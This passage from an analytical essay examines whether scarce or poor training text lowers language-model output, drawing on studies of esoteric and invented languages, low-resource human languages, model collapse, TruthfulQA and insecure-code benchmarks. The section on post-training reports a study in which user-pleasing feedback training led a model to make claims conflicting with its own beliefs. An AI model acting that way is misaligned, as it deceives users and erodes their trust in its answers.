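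Even so, the success with Brainfuck depended heavily on plentiful examples of other kinds of code. The agents wrote Python, which is among the most common languages in any training set, and the training data is also full of compilers, parsers and other programs that produce code. The result therefore changes the scarcity prediction but does not refute it. The model still needs enough examples of some way to reach the answer, but these need not be texts on the subject itself. GPT-5.4 is still much better at Python than at Brainfuck, which matters if the user needs to read or edit the Brainfuck but does not affect whether the program works.

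The critic would also have to explain the 29 problems that GPT-5.4 solved without a generator. It had solved only two when given a single attempt at each problem, and it received no training on Brainfuck between the two tests. Most of the improvement probably came from running the code, seeing what went wrong and trying again. The earlier test allowed five revisions, which were too few to show much improvement.

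The weak form, that output tends to be worse where examples are fewer, fits the results better. Every agent except GPT-5.4 solved fewer problems in most of the rare languages than top models solve in Python. Among the four rare languages, however, the number of repositories doesn't predict performance well. Brainfuck has the most by far, yet Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini had their worst results in it, and all six agents did best, or tied for best, in Whitespace. Four languages are too few for a reliable trend, but something other than rarity clearly matters a great deal.

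### Are these languages simply hard?

The languages' deliberate awkwardness may also have contributed to the low scores in March. Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone does not usually make leading models' scores collapse, citing models' olympiad medals, new mathematical results, and high accuracy in less common but practical languages such as Rust. They argue that scores fall to single digits only when the surface form is almost absent from the training data.

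I don't find this reply convincing. Proving a theorem and tracking a pointer through thousands of symbols are difficult in different ways, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. Rust is less common than Python, but its designers also meant people to use it, so the comparison changes both rarity and awkwardness, as the original experiment did.

The later study offers better evidence, and for Brainfuck it mostly supports the view that the language is hard. GPT-5.4 solved nearly everything once it used Python for the bookkeeping. Writing a correct generator still requires knowing what each of the eight commands does and which combinations add, copy or compare, so generators would have failed too if unfamiliarity with Brainfuck had been the main obstacle. The bookkeeping would be troublesome even in a language with a million repositories, although more training examples might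 have taught the model safer ways to do it.

Scarcity is a more plausible cause of the early failures on Whitespace. Its commands resemble those of a simple processor, and most agents did well on it when they could use tools. The models in March failed because they could not keep to an output format that almost no training text uses. More Whitespace programs in the training data might well have fixed that.

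Data on human performance would help separate the explanations, but nobody has reported how long experienced programmers take to solve these problems. One of the researchers wrote reference solutions to most of them using only the documentation and the interpreter, so most of the tasks are possible for a person with the same material. A firmer answer would need the training experiment with an invented language that Sharma and Chopra describe.

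The two studies suggest three things to check when a task is rare. The agents had a complete description of the rules, a way to test each attempt, and a familiar language in which to do the difficult part. A company's internal programming language usually meets all three conditions, even if no model has trained on it. A human language learned from a grammar book meets only the first, and only in part. It fails the second because no program reports an error when a sentence sounds wrong.

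### Rules for languages that don't exist

Models can sometimes follow unfamiliar rules without any tools. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, published in September 2026, described invented languages to models in ordinary English, without any examples of correct output. It tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, the base model Llama 3, and Qwen3 with its reasoning switched on and off, collecting 50 answers per rule from each. The researchers searched eight large training datasets for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in a few unrelated places.

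One experiment used pairs of letters that rarely occur together in English. Some prompts listed the pairs but asked for a normal English story, while others described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely repeated unusual material from the prompt, both kinds of prompt should have produced about the same number of rare pairs. In GPT-4o's typical English story, rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs, compared with 57% in the invented language. Llama 3 used very few rare pairs in either case, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

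Another rule required models to add an irrelevant verb after each verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". At first, the added verbs tended to be close in meaning to the originals, as neighboring verbs in English usually are. When the prompt specified that the two verbs should be unrelated, their similarity fell in every model. The instruction concerned how the verbs' meanings should relate, and no word in the prompt could have indicated which verb to choose.

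The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages. In one, "-qw" marked the past tense, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the other, the same endings marked the future, past and present respectively, so copying them would change the tense of every verb. About 15 such rules applied at once, covering word order, family relationships and metaphors as well as tense. All the models' translations were closer to the correct one than random strings of letters were, and Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes got it exactly right.

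Scores fell sharply when the translation had to consist mainly of digits and punctuation, with no characters in common with the prompt. On a scale where 1 means the answer shares all its short character sequences with the correct one, the typical score was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning and 0.06 for GPT-4o, the next best. OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0. With reasoning switched off, the same Qwen3 model did no better than GPT-4o, so most of its lead came from working in steps.

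These results count against the idea that models can only reproduce familiar sequences of words, because the correct answers were sequences that hardly occur anywhere. They are weaker evidence about base models, since the only one in the study, Llama 3, failed to separate the two kinds of story and could not handle the digit language at all. The study's measures also give credit for partly correct answers, so "following a rule" here often means getting closer to the correct answer without reaching it.

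The decline from letters to digits fits the weak scarcity prediction, although the digit language also had about two more rules. The decline also resembles the early results on Whitespace, where models knew the rules from the prompt but kept reverting to familiar forms of output. All the models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores probably understate what current models can do.

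## Human languages with little written text

The prediction that scarce training text leads to worse output should hold better for human languages with little written text than for obscure programming languages, because a human language has far more words and exceptions than Brainfuck has commands. In 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives and Sudan to bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models while nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The same languages can also be used to test the prediction about quality.

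English accounts for more than 40% of the pages in Common Crawl, the web archive used to train Olmo 3. Swahili and Yoruba each account for well under 0.1%, although both have tens of millions of speakers. Researchers call such languages low-resource because little text is available for training. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in and around Nigeria but is missing from most large multilingual datasets.

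### The same questions in different languages

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives each model's score in 15 languages as a percentage of its own score in English. The test consists of multiple-choice questions on general and academic knowledge. An October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* has similar figures for older models:

| Language | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
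|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.6% | 98.0% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Hindi | 80.1% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 72.9% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 64.7% | 89.5% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 46.1% | 78.9% | 87.0% | 98.5% |

Between Opus 4 and Fable 5.2, the gap between Yoruba and English shrank from 21 points to 1.5. The languages with the least text still come last, so the weak form of the scarcity prediction holds, but in the strongest model the difference is tiny. Small models still lose much more. (The two versions of the test may not be identical, and guessing alone gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.)

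Other tests from 2025 and 2026 show larger gaps, mostly in weaker models. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 did better on average in English than in African languages, and better in Zulu and Hausa than in Wolof. In *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking test, most models scored low in Wolof, Twi and Yoruba, while GPT-5.2 did substantially better. The task itself was partly responsible for the low scores, since adding worked examples to the prompt raised some models' scores by up to 43 points.

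A model's own list of supported languages is a poor guide to what it can read. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) describes a prompt written almost entirely in Balinese, which is not on GPT-5.4's list. The prompt allowed the model to answer that it could not do the task, but GPT-5.4 correctly translated a sentence about a girl's first day at school.

### Writing is harder than reading

A multiple-choice test measures whether a model understands a question and knows the answer, but not whether it can write in the language. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) sorted the mistakes a large Qwen3 model made on one such test. In Bengali and Chinese, over 96% of the mistakes came from missing knowledge rather than from misreading the question. The models they examined also did nearly all their reasoning in English,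 whatever the language of the question.

To test writing, they had each model translate 200 English texts through a chain of four languages and back into English. Another model compared the result with the original, starting from 100 points and deducting 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A translation passed if it kept at least 80 points. These are the percentages that passed:

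| Model | Large languages | Mid-sized languages | African chain | South American chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 94.7% | 78.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0% | 81.3% | 60.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, with reasoning | 89.5% | 82.0% | 41.0% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 76.3% | 56.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The African chain ran through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The best model did almost as well in mid-sized languages as in the largest ones, which have far more text, so performance is not proportional to the amount of data. Performance dropped sharply only in the smallest languages.

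The chain results make a single translation look worse than it is. Four of the five steps in the South American chain go into or out of Quechua or Guarani. If those four steps each succeeded 80% of the time, independently, the whole chain would succeed 41% of the time, which is about Gemini's result. Gemma's result corresponds to about 45% per step.

The test may be too lenient in another respect, because the model reads its own Quechua and could recover the meaning from sentences that a native speaker would find odd or wrong. Skorobogat and colleagues found that their scores closely matched people's preferences on a public website that compares chatbots, but they checked this with six models and seven large languages, so the match is weak evidence about Quechua.

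Reasoning slightly raised DeepSeek V3.2's average on the African and South American chains, from 1.0% to 7.2%, but Gemma did worse with it. A model can solve an unfamiliar cipher by reasoning because the steps are common, but reasoning can't supply a Guarani word the model never learned.

### What carries over from other languages

To answer a chemistry question in Yoruba, a model has to understand the Yoruba words, but it can learn the chemistry from English. The amount of Yoruba text therefore limits only part of the task. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku offers some evidence of how this works. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same internal representations for all three, along with others specific to each language. All three languages have plenty of written text, though, and a language with little may connect less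 well to the shared representations.

Related languages also share words and grammar. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) tested translation into English from three languages with very little text. It used chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a human one. Without any help, GPT-5.2 scored 12.0 on Kalamang, an endangered Papuan language from Indonesia, and 10.8 on Mandan, an endangered Native American language. It scored 19.6 on Tuatschin, a Swiss dialect of Romansh, probably because its training data contained other varieties of Romansh. A model can therefore translate one language much better than another that is equally rare. *AfriNLLB* (2026) makes a similar point about African languages that have borrowed words from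 Arabic, English, French, Portuguese or Spanish.

*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of transfer can be limited to close relatives of the training languages. The researchers trained a small Qwen3 model to imitate translations from four varieties of Romansh and seven other languages. On two varieties of Romansh left out of the training, its score on chrF, a version of the measure that counts only characters, rose from 32 to 55. On five languages from other families, including Kalamang and Wolof, its average score fell from 18 to 9, because the training had made it worse at using a dictionary for them.

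Developers can also add translated text. *From LLM to NMT* (2024) used a Claude model to generate training data for a conventional translation program, which then matched or beat Google Translate between Yoruba and English. *CoPiT* (2026) took real texts in the traditional Mongolian script and generated translations into other languages. Translation generally improved as the researchers added more of this data. Counting the web pages in a language may therefore underestimate how much of that language a model has trained on.

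### Dialect, idiom and local knowledge

Standard Arabic is a large language, but Sudanese Arabic is mostly spoken. *Beyond Understanding (2025)* tested six open models on figurative language from across the Arab world. The models averaged 96% on Standard Arabic and 78% on Sudanese. The smallest Llama model got 50% on Sudanese, while the largest got 95%, the same as on Standard Arabic. The scores are in steps of five points, so there were probably only about 20 Sudanese questions, too few for a precise comparison. None of these tests covers Dhivehi, which has no large, closely related dialect that a model could also learn from.

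*DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) tested 19 open models on knowledge questions in several Arabic dialects and found that they did substantially worse than in Standard Arabic and English. Telling the models which dialect to expect did not reliably help. A model's ability to identify a dialect was only moderately related to its ability to reason in it.

Training on more Arabic does not solve every problem. *Jais 3* (2026), a family of models built for Arabic, does very well at translation and at converting Moroccan Arabic between scripts. But on knowledge questions in dialect, its largest model scored about 11 points below Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose model. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Jais model activates only about 4 billion parameters at a time. Still, the result suggests that broad knowledge learned from other languages can help more with such questions than extra text in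 the dialect.

Idioms are difficult even in well-documented languages, because their meaning doesn't follow from the words. Averaged over all models and chains, 31% of informal texts passed the round-trip tests, compared with 62% of texts that tested basic meaning.

Local customs are harder still, because people may never have written about them in any language. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) asked eight models about customs in the Nigerian states of Imo and Ebonyi. The models were better at picking the right answer from a list than at writing a culturally sound one, and every model tested did significantly worse when the questions were in Igbo rather than English. The paper calls their answers "fluent but foreign". In such cases, the model has seen little of the language and few descriptions of the custom.

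### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

A model may be able to learn a language from its prompt instead of its training data. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested this in 2023 with Kalamang. A linguist had recently documented the language in a 500-page grammar and a dictionary, and models had almost no other Kalamang text to learn from. Given these materials, the best model at the time scored 45.8 on chrF when translating from English into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 57.0. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole grammar at once, scored 59.1.

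Many people took this as proof that a model could learn a language by reading its rules. However, a grammar book also contains hundreds of example sentences with translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the examples from the explanations and gave them to a smaller Gemini 1.5 model in different combinations. The scores are on chrF++:

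| Part of the book in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The book's example sentences made up less than a fifth of its text but accounted for most of the improvement. The whole book did slightly better than the examples alone for translation into Kalamang, but Aycock and colleagues found that they could predict a prompt's score from how many of the test's words appeared in it. The explanations may therefore have helped because they mention Kalamang words. With word-by-word glosses added, the examples alone scored 33.7, while a small translation program trained on the same sentences for an hour reached 34.2.

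The books helped even less with languages in which the model already had some ability. Giving it the whole Guarani grammar lowered its score for translation into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2.

Later results are mostly similar. Shaw and colleagues repeated the Kalamang test with GPT-4.1, which scored 17.4 on chrF with no materials, 44.7 with the explanations, 56.7 with the example sentences and 58.2 with both. Šnajdr and colleagues left one kind of material at a time out of both training and prompts. The score for translation into Kalamang fell by 8.4 points without the dictionary, 7.3 without the example sentences and 1.5 without the grammar passages.

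The models learned from examples and made little use of rules, but this is weaker evidence for the stochastic-parrot view than it may seem. No example contained the sentence the model had to translate, so it had to find the right words in several places and combine them. In the tests with "-qw" endings, models also followed written rules for invented languages. Those prompts stated at most a couple of dozen rules in plain English, whereas the Kalamang grammar is a technical description written for linguists.

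People have trouble with grammar books too. Shaw and colleagues gave a trained linguist who did not know Kanuri a grammar and a dictionary and had him translate 102 English sentences. GPT-4.1 translated the same sentences. Judges compared each version with a native speaker's translation, and 100 would mean that they preferred the two equally often:

| Translator and materials | Meaning | Naturalness |
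|---|---|---|
| Linguist, with grammar and dictionary | 27 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1, with grammar and dictionary | 21 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1, with example sentences and dictionary | 29 | 15 |

With so few sentences, the differences between translators could be due to chance. All three did badly, though they were better at conveying meaning than at sounding natural. The materials seem to have been a large part of the problem, because a human reader could not learn much more from them. The Kanuri sentences were also longer and more complicated than those in the Kalamang test, which suggests that the Kalamang scores were high partly because the sentences were easy.

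Training with rewards can improve a model's use of such materials. Šnajdr and colleagues also trained the small Qwen3 model on its own attempts, using the chrF score as the reward and including a dictionary, examples and grammar passages in the prompt. Its average score on the five unrelated languages rose from 18 to 27, while training by imitation had halved it. One Kalamang sentence meant "Granny Ruslan's grandmother is still strong". The model translated it as "Nina Ruslan speaks a strong word" without the materials and exactly right with them. Scores in the twenties are still poor. But the model had not been trained on these languages in either experiment, so it must have become better at learning from the prompt.

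### Machine-written text in small corpora

Training on generated text helps with a small language only if the text is good enough. *TopXGen* (2025) says its method needs a model that already understands the language fairly well. Ravikumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash replace words in real sentences from grammar books, following the grammar, and then trained the same model on the results. They compared 32 versions of this method with training on the books' real sentences alone. For Kalamang, 75% of the versions did better than the real sentences alone, but for Mandan only 16% did. Mandan puts much of a sentence's meaning into long, complex verbs, so replacing a word correctly is much harder.

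Poor machine translations stay on the web, where they can become training data. Suppose people have written 100 million words in a small language, and a website adds 100 million words of poor machine translation. Half the text in that language is now machine-written, and the next model learns the language partly from the previous model's mistranslations. In a language with 10 trillion words online, the same website would add one word in 100,000. Filters may not help, because they can mistake unusual human writing for machine-written text.

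Model collapse is the decline that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models. Rare words and constructions tend to disappear first, because a model that slightly underestimates how common a rare word is will use it slightly too seldom, leaving even fewer examples for the next model. In *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (May 2026), Jarvis, Klein and colleagues argued that this threatens small languages and marginalised communities most, because their text is already rare. They also expect it to make progress more expensive. In a theoretical model they cite, cutting the error tenfold normally takes ten times as much data, but a hundred times as much if 10% of the data is synthetic.

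Their own experiment is preliminary, as they acknowledge. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of sentences in several European and Asian languages written in the Latin alphabet. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability, was higher for Indonesian and Albanian than for English and French. When they added sentences that GPT-2 had generated, perplexity fell for every language and the languages began to overlap.

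Some fall was to be expected, because models usually assign higher probability to their own output than to human writing. The largest changes were in Swedish and Polish, not in Indonesian or Albanian, so the result doesn't clearly show that the rarest languages are affected most. The measurements came from the original GPT-2, and the experiment did not test whether a later model would write any of these languages worse.

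The main objection to fears of model collapse is that real text accumulates alongside synthetic text. Jarvis and colleagues cite work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that the most dramatic collapses come from unrealistic experiments in which each model's output replaces all the earlier data. Other researchers have found that models can stabilise after some generations when enough real data remains. Users also usually choose the language a multilingual model writes in, and this may keep small languages from disappearing from its output.

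Jarvis and colleagues reply that these arguments assume plentiful real text. The objection and the reply can both be right. If people add 2 million words a year to the small language's 100 million human-written words, and programs add 10 million a year, 55% of the text is still human-written after ten years, but the share keeps falling towards 17%. All the human text is still there, so a developer who can identify it loses nothing, but one who trains on everything gets a worse mixture each year.

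It is uncertain whether small languages have a higher share of machine-written text than large ones. Jarvis and colleagues think it plausible, because generating text is cheap everywhere while producing and collecting human text costs money, but they allow that the share could be similar in all languages. Most experiments on model collapse have used theoretical models, tightly controlled datasets or large languages, so there is little direct evidence about what happens to a small language over several generations of models.

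## Subjects on which most training examples are bad

Text in small languages is often both scarce and poor, so it is hard to tell which problem lowers the quality of a model's output. The majority prediction is that output is poor where most training examples are bad. Testing it requires subjects with plenty of text, much of it bad. Popular misconceptions and insecure program code seem to fit. Researchers have also deliberately added bad text to training data and measured the effect.

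### Popular misconceptions

For *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, all of which some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. They wanted to provoke "imitative falsehoods", false answers that are probable given the training data. For example, when they asked GPT-3 whether coughing can stop a heart attack, it replied that coughing can help.

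An answer counted as truthful if it contained no false statement, so "No comment" passed. The best result came from the largest GPT-3, which answered 58% of the questions truthfully when given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on questions with the same form but no misconception behind them. These results are what we would expect if models follow the majority of their training examples, because a better imitator reproduces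 a shared mistake more reliably. The researchers also ran the models at temperature 0, which favours the most common answer.

The test exaggerates the problem, however. Lin and colleagues tried 437 of the questions on GPT-3 while writing them and dropped any that it consistently got right. Small models also scored well partly because their answers contained so little information.

The researchers also did not count how many training texts repeat each misconception. When they gave GPT-3 the question "Who really caused 9/11?", it generated an answer blaming the US government, although most texts about the attacks surely do not blame the government. The word "really" probably led to this answer, because people who phrase the question that way are often conspiracy theorists. If so, the answer depends on the most common claim in texts that resemble the prompt, rather than in all texts on the subject.

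### What post-training changed

Lin and colleagues expected that training with goals other than imitation would improve truthfulness more than making models larger. Early results supported this. InstructGPT and several other models released soon after the test did better than the original ones, though still far worse than the person. Scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, so it is unclear how often they still repeat popular misconceptions, or whether larger models still do so more often.

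Post-training can also make models less truthful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The match between the model's claims and its beliefs fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). Its beliefs, estimated with multiple-choice questions, had not become less accurate, so it was making claims that conflicted with them.

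Popular misconceptions are therefore no longer a clean test of the majority prediction. A post-trained model may avoid a common myth because graders preferred the truth, or state a falsehood because graders liked it. In either case, the number of training texts on each side only partly explains the answer.

### Insecure code

A program can do its job and still let an attacker in, and its author may never notice. Public code therefore contains many insecure examples. Researchers can test the programs a model writes by attacking them.

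*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code. The researchers wrote 89 unfinished programs and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. They checked the 1,689 resulting programs, mostly with an automatic scanner, and found that about 40% had security vulnerabilities.

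One of their examples is a shopping-list program that asks how many items the user wants and reserves memory for that many. It never checks whether the number is reasonable, so a user can make it reserve an enormous amount. Pearce and colleagues explained such results by the fact that Copilot produces the most likely completion, which isn't necessarily the best one.

The 40% figure does not show that Copilot matched its training data. The researchers chose situations in which a careless solution would be insecure, and nobody knows what share of comparable public code has the same flaws. If that share were 60%, Copilot's code would have been more secure than its examples. The study also didn't check whether the programs worked.

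Newer tests check both whether model-written code works and whether it withstands attacks. *CWEval* (2025) runs a separate set of tests for each on short functions. *BaxBench* (2025) does the same with 392 tasks that require a complete web backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. In the first *BaxBench* results, attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that worked.

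### Whether security has kept up

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, followed seven families of models through three successive versions each. They gave 32 models the 119 tasks in *CWEval*, without mentioning security in the prompts, and collected 100 answers per task from each model. In every family, the newest main model wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the first did.

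They measured the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that both worked and were secure. For OpenAI's main models, the gap shrank from 30 points with GPT-4o to 13 with GPT-5.6 Sol. For Google's, it barely changed, but this hides a large improvement, as the published figures show:

| | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that work | 69% | 94% |
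| Programs that work and are secure | 38% | 66% |
| Programs that work but are insecure | 31% | 28% |
| Insecure share of working programs | 45% | 30% |

On these short functions, security has improved at least as fast as correctness. In most families it improved faster, partly because correctness was already high and had less room to rise. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, however, wrote code that worked but was insecure 13% of the time.

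In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues used the same test on GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama and were more pessimistic. They found small security improvements for GPT and Claude and none for Llama, and concluded that better coding ability doesn't automatically bring better security. Llama isn't typical of open models, however, since Santos de Moura and colleagues found that all five of their open families narrowed the gap by at least one measure.

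Progress looks much slower on changes to large projects. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 186 features from open-source Python projects that averaged 236,000 lines of code. Programmers had first written each feature with a vulnerability that was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature, asked an agent to write it again, and ran human-written tests for function and security.

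The agent with the most working solutions, Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-Agent framework, got 57% of the features working, but only 11.8% were also secure. One of its failures was a password check in Django, a popular framework for websites. The secure version does extra work for accounts with no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately for these accounts, so an attacker could use the difference in timing to find out which usernames exist.

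Newer models did not reliably close this gap. With the OpenHands framework, Gemini 3 Pro got 50.5% of the features working, compared with 19.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the share that was also secure rose only from 8.1% to 10.8%. With SWE-Agent, both shares roughly doubled.

Results from 2026 vary enormously between tests. Endor Labs, a security company, ranks coding agents on real-world tasks in its *Agent Security League*, and *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested Claude Code on 48 tasks:

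| Test | Model or agent | Works | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-Agent | 57% | 11.8% |
| Endor Labs | GPT-5.5, Cursor | 84.9% | 24% |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Code | 94.2% | 86.7% |

The tasks differ too much for these rows to show a trend. Zhao and colleagues chose features that a person had already got wrong, so the low scores in their study don't apply to ordinary programming.

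Veracode (2026), which sells security testing, reports that the average security score of the models it tests has stayed at about 56% for a year, although nearly all of their code compiles. The best model in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, GPT-5.5, scored 68%, while six of the eleven new models scored between 50% and 53%. This doesn't contradict the results for short functions, because an average over many models can stay flat while individual model families improve.

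### Why insecure code persists

Models have hardly improved at avoiding one flaw. If a program copies a user's message into its log without removing line breaks, the user can add a second line that looks like a genuine log entry. Nearly all the models in both long-term studies made this mistake almost every time. Cannavale and colleagues attribute it to insecure habits in the training data that models cannot override.

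This is plausible, but neither study counted how often public code removes the line breaks. Most of that code may also be harmless in its original program, because many programs log only messages they generate. It becomes a bad example when a model copies it into a program that logs text from strangers. Grading training examples as good or bad therefore requires knowing what the new code is for.

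Comparing programming languages gives a better idea of the cause. One group of tasks involves checking a digital signature, which is safe only if the program requires a particular algorithm. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that this requirement was missing from 73% of working programs in Go and 71% in C, but only 4% in Python. Almost every Python program named an algorithm because the usual Python library does not run without one.

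On another task, which involved reading a common type of data file, 80% of the working Python programs were insecure, compared with none of the JavaScript ones. Most of the Python programs used an unsafe function that the prompt had already imported, while the JavaScript library is safe by default.

Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models take the shortest path that the language or prompt offers. This fits the majority prediction if the shortest path is also the most common one in public code, as it often will be. The results can't distinguish between the two explanations, but they suggest that making the safe function the default would help without requiring new training data.

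Some flaws have become more common in code written by newer models, which imitation does not explain well. Earlier models wrote code that searched a text for the exact words the user supplied. Code from the newest Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek models treated those words as a search pattern, in which special symbols can stand for many different strings. This is more flexible, but an attacker who controls both the pattern and the text can make the search use up the computer's resources. The newer models seem to have introduced the flaw by attempting a more general solution.

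Developers' choice of rewards probably matters too. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, an insecure program can pass its tests and get the full reward unless the tests include an attack. Zhao and colleagues suggest that current post-training for reasoning can greatly improve correctness without improving security enough.

Models can often write more secure code when asked to. According to *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's published score for correct and secure code on *BaxBench* rose from 56% to 69% when the prompt named the specific risks. In the paper's own run, which had only 28 pairs of tasks, the score rose from 61% to 82%. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that even a general instruction to follow good security practice helped substantially on backends, and that the security of the surrounding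 code also affected the results.

Such instructions helped less on large projects. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which kind of weakness to avoid, the share of features that were both working and secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to choose the likely risks from a list, that share rose to 14.5%, but the share of features that worked, secure or not, fell from 57% to 50%.

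Some of these losses in function are not real mistakes. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* examined six tasks that failed only when the prompt included security requirements. In four of them, the new code was stricter than the test expected. One program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1".

If most comparable public code is insecure, the strong form of the majority prediction is false for short functions, because Gemini 3.1 Pro usually wrote secure code without any reminder and GPT-5.6 Sol did so even more often. The weak form fits the results better, since the flaws that persist tend to be ones that go unnoticed in ordinary code. But nobody has measured the share of insecure examples for each flaw and compared it with the models' error rates, as a proper test would require.

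### Adding junk while keeping the good examples

Training a model from scratch allows a cleaner experiment, because the researcher can keep the number of good examples fixed and change only the amount of bad text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with invented biographies that each gave a person's date and city of birth, university, field of study, employer and place of work.

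Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much knowledge a model had stored, in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question with equally likely answers. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in the training data, in varied wording, models stored about 2 bits per parameter. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore hold about 14 billion bits at best, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the contents of English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

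They then added seven tokens of junk for every useful one. The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people, so many that each appeared less than once on average. The table compares how much useful knowledge the models stored with the result for 100 statements and no junk:

| Added text | Times each useful fact appears | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% |
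| Junk about 100 million people | 100 | 5% |
| Junk about 100 million people | 300 | 33% |
| Junk about 100 million people | 1,000 | 77% |
| The same junk, with useful texts labelled | 100 | 50% |
| The same junk, with useful texts labelled | 300 | 100% |
| Repetitive text about 1,000 people | 100 | 100% |

The second row is strong evidence that bad text can do harm even when good examples are no scarcer. When each fact was stated 100 times, the junk reduced the amount the model stored by a factor of 20. Tripling the length of training made up for much, but not all, of the loss.

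The label was a single special token at the start of every useful text. Nobody told the model what it meant. The model learned during training that texts beginning with this token were worth remembering, and the loss fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. On real web pages, a domain name such as wikipedia.org could serve the same purpose. (Whether users can also put such a label in a prompt to get better answers is a separate question.)

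These results support the majority prediction less directly than they seem to. The junk consisted of details about other people, which were neither false nor in conflict with the useful facts, so it was more like product serial numbers than popular myths. Repetitive text did no harm, even though it too made up seven eighths of the training data. The experiment therefore shows that large amounts of unrelated detail can leave a model with less useful knowledge, not that a model adopts the majority's mistakes. The models were also small, and everything they learned was written in the same few kinds of sentence.

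### Filtering and bad text that helps

The obvious remedy is to remove the bad examples, as Olmo 3's developers did when they filtered web pages by quality. They also midtrained the model on better text, some of it much like a textbook, and its mathematics scores rose sharply as a result. Part of that gain probably came from training for the test itself.

Training on better examples does not always improve both the security of a model's code and how well it works. SafeCoder fine-tunes models on secure code. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite its developers' finding that it makes code more secure without making it work less well. But *CWEval* tested a SafeCoder model and found that it produced much less code that was both working and secure than the original model did. Both findings could be right, since the method may reduce the kinds of flaw covered by its examples but make the model worse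 at other programming tasks.

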